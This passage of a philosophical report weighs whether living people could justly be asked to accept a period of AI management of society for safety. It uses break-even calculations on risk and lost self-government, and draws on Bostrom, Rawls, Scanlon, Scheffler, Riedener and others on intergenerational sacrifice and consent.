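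Another commenter, habryka, objected to using a person-affecting view at all. He said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, so their behaviour is closer to serving existing people than to treating all possible people equally. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not caring about extinction as long as everyone alive was happy.

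A third reader reran the model to test how much this difference matters. In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried. People with only a moderate concern for their descendants would therefore wait far longer than Bostrom's tables suggest. This favours caution before a launch, and it gives living people who care about their descendants another reason to want the safety that the accumulation period is supposed to bring.

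Another objection concerns footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk *x* could also stand for the fraction of the population expected to die at launch. One reader noticed that two deals are then equally good under the simple model. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and a 3 per cent chance that everybody lives 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people certainly die so that the remaining 3 per cent can live that long. Nearly everyone would find the second deal horrifying, but the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, since there would probably be no survivors to produce them.

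Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the simple model omits, such as diminishing returns to extra years. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to.

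This is a fair defence against the charge that he recommended the gamble. But he distinguishes the two deals by how people die and how benefits are distributed, and an average number of life-years measures neither. The same problem would arise if only one person in ten received the anti-ageing treatment. Average life expectancy would rise to 176 years and, under the model, a risk of up to 77 per cent would be acceptable, although nine people in ten would bear that risk without benefiting. Another reader had asked why anybody should expect universal access.

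In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of people on Earth should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. He also regards the paper's limitation to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies readers will take from it.

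Häggström offers no survey, and people's first reaction to a strange question may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly addresses consent. He said one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the processes that settle the outcome probably won't be the morally best or most legitimate ones. He also conceded that people would probably misuse the paper in the way Kulveit feared. Separating the two questions is reasonable in a paper about timing, but it leaves much unanswered for someone who objects to other people, or machines, making the decisions. A majority vote for the accumulation period would at least make its start an act of self-government, as it did in the imaginary town.

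Other readers complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely medicine is to cure ageing without superintelligence. He does show that a longer wait would be acceptable if it did, and he told one reader that such progress would be a good way to justify a slower pace, although progress has been slow so far. For the accumulation period, that likelihood determines how much credit the plan deserves. If people would live for 1,400 years even without the plan, those years are not one of its benefits, though protecting them could be.

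### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, and none of its figures is a forecast. It compares what people lose under AI management with what they gain in safety, and shows where the two are equal. Here *r* is the risk that the accumulation period removes, unlike Bostrom's *x*, which is the risk that launching AI creates.

Let *L* be the number of years a person can expect to live if there is no catastrophe, and *D* the length of the period in years. Without the plan, there is a chance *r* that everyone dies at the start, so the person can expect (1 − *r*) × *L* years. With the plan, she lives *L* years but loses a share *c* of the value of *D* of them, which leaves the equivalent of *L* − *c* × *D*. She gains from the plan if

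r > c × D / L.

If the period lasts longer than she does, all her remaining years fall within it and the condition is simply *r* > *c*.

In the first case, people have 40 years left, AI doesn't extend their lives, and the period outlasts everyone. If *c* is 30 per cent, each person loses the equivalent of 12 years, and the plan has to remove a risk of more than 30 per cent to make up for it, or more than 15 per cent if *c* is 15 per cent. The expert surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite usually put the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 1 to 10 per cent, and on those figures people now alive would lose from the plan.

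In the second case, people can expect 1,400 years of life with or without the plan, the period lasts 30 years, and nobody dies during it. Even if *c* is 50 per cent, each person loses only 15 years out of 1,400, so averting a risk of about 1.1 per cent is enough to make up for the loss.

The third case is impersonal, so it also counts the future lives that the catastrophe would prevent. Eight billion people lose 12 years each, as in the first case, or 96 billion years in total. The catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives of 100 years each, or 10¹⁸ years in total. This number of future lives lies between the smaller estimates in Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by about one in ten million is enough to make up for the 96 billion years lost.

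| Case | Share of the counted years that fall in the period | Cost share *c* | Averted risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, 40 years left | 100 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Living people, 1,400 years left | 2.1 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Everyone, including future people | 0.00003 per cent | 30 per cent | About 1 in 10 million |

In each row, the risk needed is *c* multiplied by the share of counted years that people spend under AI management. That share causes nearly all the difference between the rows. It varies by a factor of about three million, while people who disagree about self-government might put *c* at 5 per cent or at 50, a factor of ten. So two people can value self-government equally and still reach opposite conclusions about the plan, because one of them expects to live for centuries or counts people who don't yet exist.

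If lifespans stay the same, whether a living person gains also depends on age. Suppose the period lasts thirty years and removes a 10 per cent risk. The girl of 10 might have 72 years left. With a *c* of 15 per cent, she breaks even if the plan removes a risk of about 6 per cent, so she gains. The deputy head has perhaps 45 years left and a *c* of 40 per cent. She breaks even at about 27 per cent, so she loses. The retired bus driver will spend all his remaining years under AI management. Even with a *c* of only 15 per cent, he breaks even at 15 per cent, so he loses too. If AI also cured ageing in time to save him, he would gain enormously even if the plan removed no risk.

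The low figure in the second case depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount later years at Bostrom's 3 per cent, the first thirty years contain about 60 per cent of the value of a 1,400-year life, and the risk that must be averted rises from 1.1 per cent to about 30 per cent. People who doubt they will be the same person in 500 years have a similar reason to give years that distant less weight.

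The figure also assumes that the period ends. If there is a 5 per cent chance that humans never get power back and so lose half the value of all 1,400 years, the expected loss rises from 15 years to about 49, and the plan has to remove a risk of 3.5 per cent. The impersonal case changes even more. If AI management were permanent and every future person also lost 30 per cent of each year's value, the plan would again need to remove a risk of 30 per cent, because all the counted years would fall within the period. The tiny figure in the third case therefore holds only if AI management ends or future people lose nothing by it.

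The period of AI management may also create risks. If it prevented a war that had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but created a 4 per cent chance that a faulty AI system would do so, the chance of survival would rise by only about one percentage point. The benefit also depends on the alternative, since humans might remove much of the danger by building AI more slowly or by letting it guard only laboratories and weapons.

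A planner can apply the same test to each function that AI systems might take over. Suppose people would lose another 2 per cent of each year's value if AI systems ran the courts. To justify that loss in the first case, the change would have to reduce risk by two more percentage points, which seems far more than any change to the courts could achieve. In the second, it would have to reduce risk by only about 0.04 points, which is less obviously unachievable.

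### When years can't pay for self-government

All these sums are valid only if extra years of life can make up for lost self-government at some rate. The deputy head may deny that they can. If she means that no amount of safety could justify any loss of self-government, she would have to prefer a 99 per cent chance of everyone dying to a single month of AI management, which hardly anyone would. Most people accept that a government may suspend elections in a desperate war.

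She could hold the more moderate view that self-government and length of life are so different that, over a wide range of risks, neither choice is better and they aren't equally good either. She might reject the plan if it removed a risk of 2 per cent and accept it if it removed a risk of 60 per cent, but find no right answer in between. In that case there is no single break-even point, and a small change in *r* would rarely settle whether she should accept the plan.

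Multiplying *c* by *D* also assumes that every year under AI management brings the same loss. A parent may lose almost nothing if she has no say in the schools for one year, but over twelve years she may lose her say in the whole of her children's education. Many such losses grow faster than the number of years. The loss to a people as a whole might grow this way too, if it could easily recover from five years without governing but not from fifty.

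A trade can be good for someone even if nobody else has the authority to make it for her. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would give her twenty more years and she understands this. The accumulation period is a harder case because people can't refuse it individually. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everybody, a town that refuses protection may expose its neighbours, and a majority that accepts protection also decides for those who would rather take the risk.

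## Whether one generation may be asked to pay for later ones

The total gains from the accumulation period can exceed the total losses even though some people, such as the deputy headteacher, end up worse off. She could accept this and still say it would be wrong to make her bear a loss for the sake of later generations. People made the same complaint about progress long before anyone thought of AI.

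### Builders who never live in the house

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He compared them to a long line of ancestors working on a building that only the last generation is lucky enough to live in. But he thought this was unavoidable, because people develop their reason by trial and practice, and no single life is long enough to develop it fully, so each generation has to teach the next. If individuals die and the species goes on, the last generations will benefit most.

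That may explain why later people tend to live better, but it doesn't justify making earlier people live worse. Kant says the ancestors worked on the building unintentionally. They were feeding their families and competing with their neighbours, and later generations happened to benefit. The founders of an accumulation period would make earlier people live worse on purpose.

Kant's essay also gives a reason to dislike AI management in particular. He wrote as if nature had meant human beings to produce everything beyond their animal existence by their own efforts, and so to have only themselves to thank for it. A generation that received good laws and great wealth from AI systems would be enjoying things that no human had produced. But Kant also thought that people need a master to stop them abusing their freedom, and that any master they find will be another human being who needs one too.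 An incorruptible AI might solve that problem, but people would lose the achievement he valued.

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was much angrier. Understanding Society's *Alexander Herzen’s radical liberalism* (2022) quotes from *From the Other Shore*, his book about the failed revolutions of 1848. In one of the book's dialogues, a speaker asks whom people are working for if progress is the goal. He compares progress to Moloch, a god who demanded human sacrifice. Moloch moves further away as the labourers approach, and consoles them by promising that everything will be beautiful after they die. The speaker asks whether people alive today should be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on", caryatids being columns carved as women.

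Herzen's second complaint is that an infinitely remote goal is a trap. A goal should be nearer, and should at least include "the labourer's wage, or pleasure in the work done". A thirty-year accumulation period with a fixed end would meet part of this demand, because people would benefit from safety and perhaps better health during it. They would get little pleasure from the work, since AI systems would be doing it. The residents of the imaginary town, who have good schools and low taxes but no say in the town's direction, are also not much like Herzen's exhausted labourers.

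In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker applies Herzen's protest to the long reflection that MacAskill proposed. Stocker grants that the reflection might be best for everyone who will ever live, and that philosophers might love it. But many other people would have to give up new technologies and other things they could have had sooner. He doubts that 500 generations would do this for people further away in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. They might agree if they lived long enough to see the end, but whether to extend lives that far is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer first. And since whoever abandoned the plan could be first to settle the galaxy, he expects that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone to it.

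Stocker's argument is weaker against the accumulation period. MacAskill wants the long reflection to begin once the risk of extinction is close to zero, so people in its three-hundredth year would gain no safety by waiting, whereas people in an accumulation period might die if they didn't wait. However, Stocker's point about authoritarian institutions applies to both periods, and so does his worry that people could make irreversible decisions before they reach safety.

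### Rawls on saving for posterity

In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls discusses the remarks of Kant and Herzen and considers their feelings natural but misplaced. He argues that later generations cannot repay earlier ones for what they did, and that this is neither just nor unjust because nobody can change it. Justice applies instead to how much each generation saves.

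A planner who simply added up benefits could demand a great deal. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, illustrates this with a model that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey. In each period, people consume part of the capital they inherited and the rest earns a return *r*. Humanity has a constant chance *δ* of dying out, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The best share of output to save is then roughly

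(r − δ) / (η × r).

If the return is 4 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent and *η* is 1, people should save 97.5 per cent of what they produce. They would live on the remaining 2.5 per cent to enrich descendants who would already be much richer than they are.

Economists have tried to lower the figure. Setting *η* at 2 halves it, but would also require a planner to ask someone living on $36,000 a year to give up as much as half that income to spare someone on $360 a loss of 1 per cent. Discounting future welfare by 1 per cent a year also lowers the figure, but then sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would matter about as much as preventing four quadrillion deaths in 5,000 years' time. Mogensen admits that the model is a gross simplification, but notes that a more realistic version still had people saving up to half their income.

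Rawls avoids this result by giving saving a goal that people can reach. He imagines people choosing a savings principle without knowing which generation they belong to. In his later work, the right principle is the one that any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, describes the resulting duty as one of saving enough real capital to establish and preserve just institutions. Until those institutions are secure, a poor society saves little and a richer one saves more. After that, each generation need only maintain what it received. Rawls thought that a good society need not wait for great wealth. In his view, people want meaningful work in free association with others, and beyond some point wealth is more likely to hinder this than help.

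Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, justify the accumulation stage by the priority Rawls gives to basic liberties, but argue that saving is generally unjust once that stage is over. If a society already has secure institutions, whatever it adds for its successors could have gone to its own poorest members, who will probably be worse off than anyone in the richer generation that follows.

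By Rawls's standard, an accumulation period should be fairly short. AI systems could keep gathering resources until free institutions were safe from war, takeover and collapse, but the living wouldn't owe their descendants the resources around other stars. Rawls would end the period before it produced most of what the impersonal planner wants from it.

### What savers keep

A generation that saves a fifth of its income drives older cars and lives in smaller houses, but it still serves on juries and votes, including on how much to save. People in the accumulation period may be richer than their parents and still have no say in how they are governed or how much is saved. So it isn't obvious that a theory about saving money applies to giving up self-government.

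Rawls's theory puts basic liberties, including political ones, before wealth, so a society that can sustain these liberties may not trade them for higher incomes. He allows a society to deny equal liberty when that is necessary to create conditions in which everyone can eventually enjoy it. A thirty-year period without equal liberty could qualify if it prevented a hostile AI from ruling people forever, but not if it only gave humanity a larger share of the galaxies.

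He also requires each generation to preserve the just institutions it inherited. People alive now have parliaments and courts that earlier people made great sacrifices to build. If they leave their grandchildren an immensely rich world in which no human can run a court, they will have passed on more capital but less self-government than they received. A promise to hand decisions back after thirty years would meet this requirement only if people were still able to make those decisions.

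The first generation poses another difficulty. Rawls's later savers make sacrifices for their successors but benefit from their predecessors' sacrifices, while the first generation saves and inherits nothing. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* answers that the people choosing the principle would follow *maximax*, the rule of picking the option whose best possible result is best, rather than *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. That may be a good answer for people who don't know which generation they belong to, but the founders of an accumulation period know they are the first, and no earlier generation suspended its self-government to make them safe.

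Rawls's later test, whether people would want earlier generations to have followed the same principle, is still useful here. Suppose people in the 1920s could have ruled out nuclear war forever by letting an honest outside administrator run their countries for thirty years. Many people today would probably wish they had done it, but hardly anyone would if the only benefit were that everyone now owned a bigger house. Because it is easy to approve of a sacrifice other people made, a fair use of the test requires people to consider whether they would approve if they were running for office in 1925.

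### Complaints that nobody may add together

The deputy head could also object to how the impersonal planner adds up people's gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, a technician trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room. The equipment is giving him painful electric shocks, and rescuers can't free him without interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are.

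This is a *contractualist* view, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To judge what is reasonable, people compare complaints one by one. No viewer would suffer anything like what Jones is suffering, and no single person suffers all the viewers' annoyance together.

In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022), Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with anti-aggregative views, which limit how far people may add up small claims to outweigh large ones. Heikkinen thinks the conflict is so deep that longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to try to accommodate them. Emma Curran similarly argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) that people in the far future have only extremely weak complaints against those who fail to reduce catastrophic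 risks.

Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. For someone who might live for eighty years in the distant future, that is worth about seven hours of life in expectation. The true figure is much smaller, because any particular person is unlikely to be born. The impersonal planner multiplies this benefit by the number of possible people. A contractualist compares it with the deputy head's loss of 40 per cent of thirty years, equivalent to 12 years, and finds the loss far larger, however many people would each gain seven hours.

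This removes the largest number from the case for the plan, but living people could also object to going without it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take 72 years of life from the 10-year-old girl and 45 from the deputy head. The girl would lose less to AI management, because it would take 15 per cent of the value of each year from her, or the equivalent of 4.5 years over three decades. The table compares how much the deputy head would lose overall if the period of AI management went ahead with how much the girl would lose if it didn't.

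| Risk of catastrophe that the period removes | Deputy head's loss with the period | Girl's loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 9.75 years | None, since she also does better without the period |
| 10 per cent | 7.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 per cent | 3 years | 9.9 years |
| 30 per cent | None, since she also gains from the period | 17.1 years |

The deputy head has the stronger complaint until the risk reaches about 14 per cent, and above that the girl does. If AI also let everyone live for 1,400 years, each of them would lose an expected 28 years to a 2 per cent risk. Even the deputy head would then have a stronger complaint against refusing the plan than against accepting it.

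These figures discount each complaint by how likely the loss is. Some contractualists object to this. If a vaccine will kill one unknown child in a million, each child runs a tiny risk, but in a large country some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is enormous. The dispute matters less here because the catastrophe kills everybody or nobody, so the chance that the girl dies in it is the same as the chance that anyone does.

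The strict form of the view is hard to accept even when everyone affected is alive. At a risk of 10 per cent, it would put one deputy head's claim ahead of those of any number of ten-year-olds, because she would lose 7.5 years and each of them would lose 2.7. Other philosophers, such as Alex Voorhoeve, allow claims to be added together when each is large enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, a thousand lost legs might outweigh a death, but a million headaches can't. Losses of 2.7 and 7.5 years seem close enough for the smaller claims to be added together, while losses of seven hours and 12 years don't. The claims of the living would then decide the matter, and a planner may add most of them up.

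Limiting aggregation can also let small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose a government faces a thousand choices, each of which could remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, and each time it decides that so small a risk can't outweigh somebody's career. Together, those decisions leave a risk of nearly 10 per cent. So people who use this argument against the accumulation period should apply it to all the safety measures AI systems would take together, not to each one separately.

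### How much people may keep for themselves

Someone who thinks the number of people affected always matters can still deny that people must always produce the best outcome. Samuel Scheffler proposed the best-known version of this idea, an *agent-centred prerogative* that lets people give their own lives extra weight. In Mogensen's simple formulation, a person's own welfare counts in full and everyone else's counts at 1/*k*, where *k* is greater than 1. She has to make a sacrifice only if it is still worth making on this weighting. If *k* is 100, she needn't give up her life to save fewer than a hundred strangers.

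Mogensen argues that the future could hold so many people that no reasonable value of *k* would let a person refuse to die to lower the risk of extinction even slightly. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering the risk by one in a hundred million saves a hundred million lives on average. A person could refuse to die for this only if *k* were greater than a hundred million. But then she could also refuse to run a 1 per cent risk of death to save a million people for certain, which seems monstrous. Allowing even a small chance that people settle other stars raises the *k* she would need above 10²⁰. With a *k* that high, she could refuse to drive to the supermarket even if the trip would save billions of people.

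Other ways of limiting sacrifice do no better. Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. This works well for famine relief, because each share is small if every rich person gives. But Mogensen points out that saving for posterity does the most good if later generations also save, so the demands are heaviest when everyone complies. The same is true of the accumulation period, since there is less reason to secure resources for people who will waste them.

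Some utilitarians reply that morality is demanding only because the world is in a terrible state. But Ramsey's model includes no such emergency. Everyone in each generation is equally rich, and the calculation still requires them to save nearly everything. This matters for when the accumulation period should end. People may have to make large sacrifices during a war or a takeover attempt. An impersonal planner would keep asking for them afterwards, and Scheffler's view that people may largely live as they please in favourable conditions would then support the deputy head.

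The prerogative also doesn't forbid anyone else to close off her career; it only allows her to refuse to volunteer. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler defended the permission to favour one's own life but couldn't find a good rationale for rules against harming one person for the greater good. If he was right, it would not be wrong for the founders to impose the period on her when the outcome would be better. To object, she has to claim a right against them, as defenders of the person-affecting view did for people born during the period.

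### Working for people nobody can imagine

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener offers a different reason for putting the living first, one that doesn't require choosing a value for *k*. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne but finds meditation tedious, doesn't really believe the philosophy and only feels at home in her modern dance class. Her life is inauthentic because she has built it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate.

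Riedener thinks that people who devoted themselves to the far future would resemble Leah. In a million years, people's friendships, art and projects will probably be nothing like ours. He imagines descendants who can feel magnetic fields and enjoy concerts in which performers move magnets around them. Nobody alive can appreciate such a concert, and nobody can even name the real pleasures of the far future. People can want their descendants to live well only in the abstract. A donor to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom her money will help either, but she knows what it is like to be hungry or to lose a child.

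Riedener's other argument is about meaning. In his example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic. Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, and spends years teaching her, encouraging her to play the accordion and helping her through quarrels with friends. When Egan meets Imani fifty years later, he says her happy life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. This seems wrong, even though Imani wouldn't exist without him. Riedener's explanation is that what is good about Imani's life reflects Djamila's character and effort, and hardly reflects Egan's. People who affect the far future are all in Egan's position, because so many other causes come between what they do and how anybody lives in a million years.

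He concludes that the living sometimes take priority over people in the far future, however many future people there are. He still thinks societies should spend far more on the long-term future than they do, and he allows that if quadrillions of people were alive today, a chance to save them would outweigh almost anything. His argument rests on two assumptions that he acknowledges are controversial: that a good life contains things like friendship and achievement as well as pleasure, and that far-future lives will be radically different from ours. The first matters because someone who values only pleasure can easily care about future pleasure.

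AI management would spare people from devoting their lives to far-future people they can't imagine, but it would also take away much of the work they could do for people they understand. They could spend their days with people they love, and they would enjoy the safety themselves. Riedener's main example illustrates the loss. Kaya, a politician in Eritrea, grew up seeing how a lack of schooling held people back, and has a rare talent for improving schools. Riedener thinks she may choose that career over one that would do somewhat more good elsewhere, because its results would reflect who she is. If an AI already ran Eritrea's schools better than she could, she would have no such career to choose.

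That loss is easier to justify if the plan protects Kaya and her pupils than if it mainly enlarges the future. Riedener's reasons for favouring the living therefore support a short period aimed at safety and count against extending it.

### A vote to stop voting

The founders would be in a much better position if people had agreed. A labourer who chose to haul Herzen's barge for ten years might still have a hard life, but he would have less reason to complain than one who was forced to. Unanimous agreement is impossible, however, so the most anyone could hope for is a large majority in a fair vote.

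Majorities can't authorise everything, even for themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. This argument counts against a vote to make AI management permanent, but it doesn't rule out a vote for ten or thirty years of it with a way to stop early.

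Suppose 70 per cent of voters approve suspending self-government and 30 per cent don't. People who lose an ordinary election have to accept the result, but they can start campaigning against it immediately and try again in a few years. The losers of this vote might lose both chances. They would then be worse off than the losers of any normal vote, and having voted once would be a poor reason for them to accept the result permanently. They would need a date for the next vote, the freedom to organise before it, and a civil service with enough humans in it to carry out the result.

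The majority may overrule dissenters to protect people from danger, and that reason also limits what it may impose on them. A town's neighbours have a strong case for including it in a common defence, but the town endangers nobody by keeping its own school board. Similarly, seventy per cent of the world may reasonably decide that AI systems will guard the laboratories and the weapons, but this gives them no authority over what children in dissenting towns learn about the last war.

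Children are a harder case because nobody asks them. Parents often make very large decisions for their children. A couple who emigrate may change their daughter's language, schooling and citizenship without her consent, though she can usually go back when she grows up. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, because their freedom belongs to them. If parents voted for thirty years of AI management, a girl who was 10 at the time of the vote would be committed until she was 40, which is 22 years after parents normally stop making decisions for a child.

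In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next, and he proposed that every constitution and law expire after a generation. He put a generation at about 19 years because he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. If everyone lived to 80 and became an adult at 18, the same calculation would now give 31 years. After those 31 years, half the adults would be people who had been too young to vote when they began or hadn't been born.

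For the girl, 31 years is far too long. A vote every ten years would reach her at 20, and the boy born in the twelfth year of the period at 18. Staying in the town would not mean that either of them had agreed. David Hume made this point about people who remain in the country of their birth. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. If AI systems managed affairs everywhere, people would have nowhere else to go.

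Much would depend on the default outcome if the vote was close or few people turned out. If the period continued unless a majority ended it, it could last indefinitely because people were comfortable and nobody campaigned to end it. If it ended unless a majority renewed it, those who wanted more time would have to make their case to people like the girl, but AI management might lapse while the danger remained.
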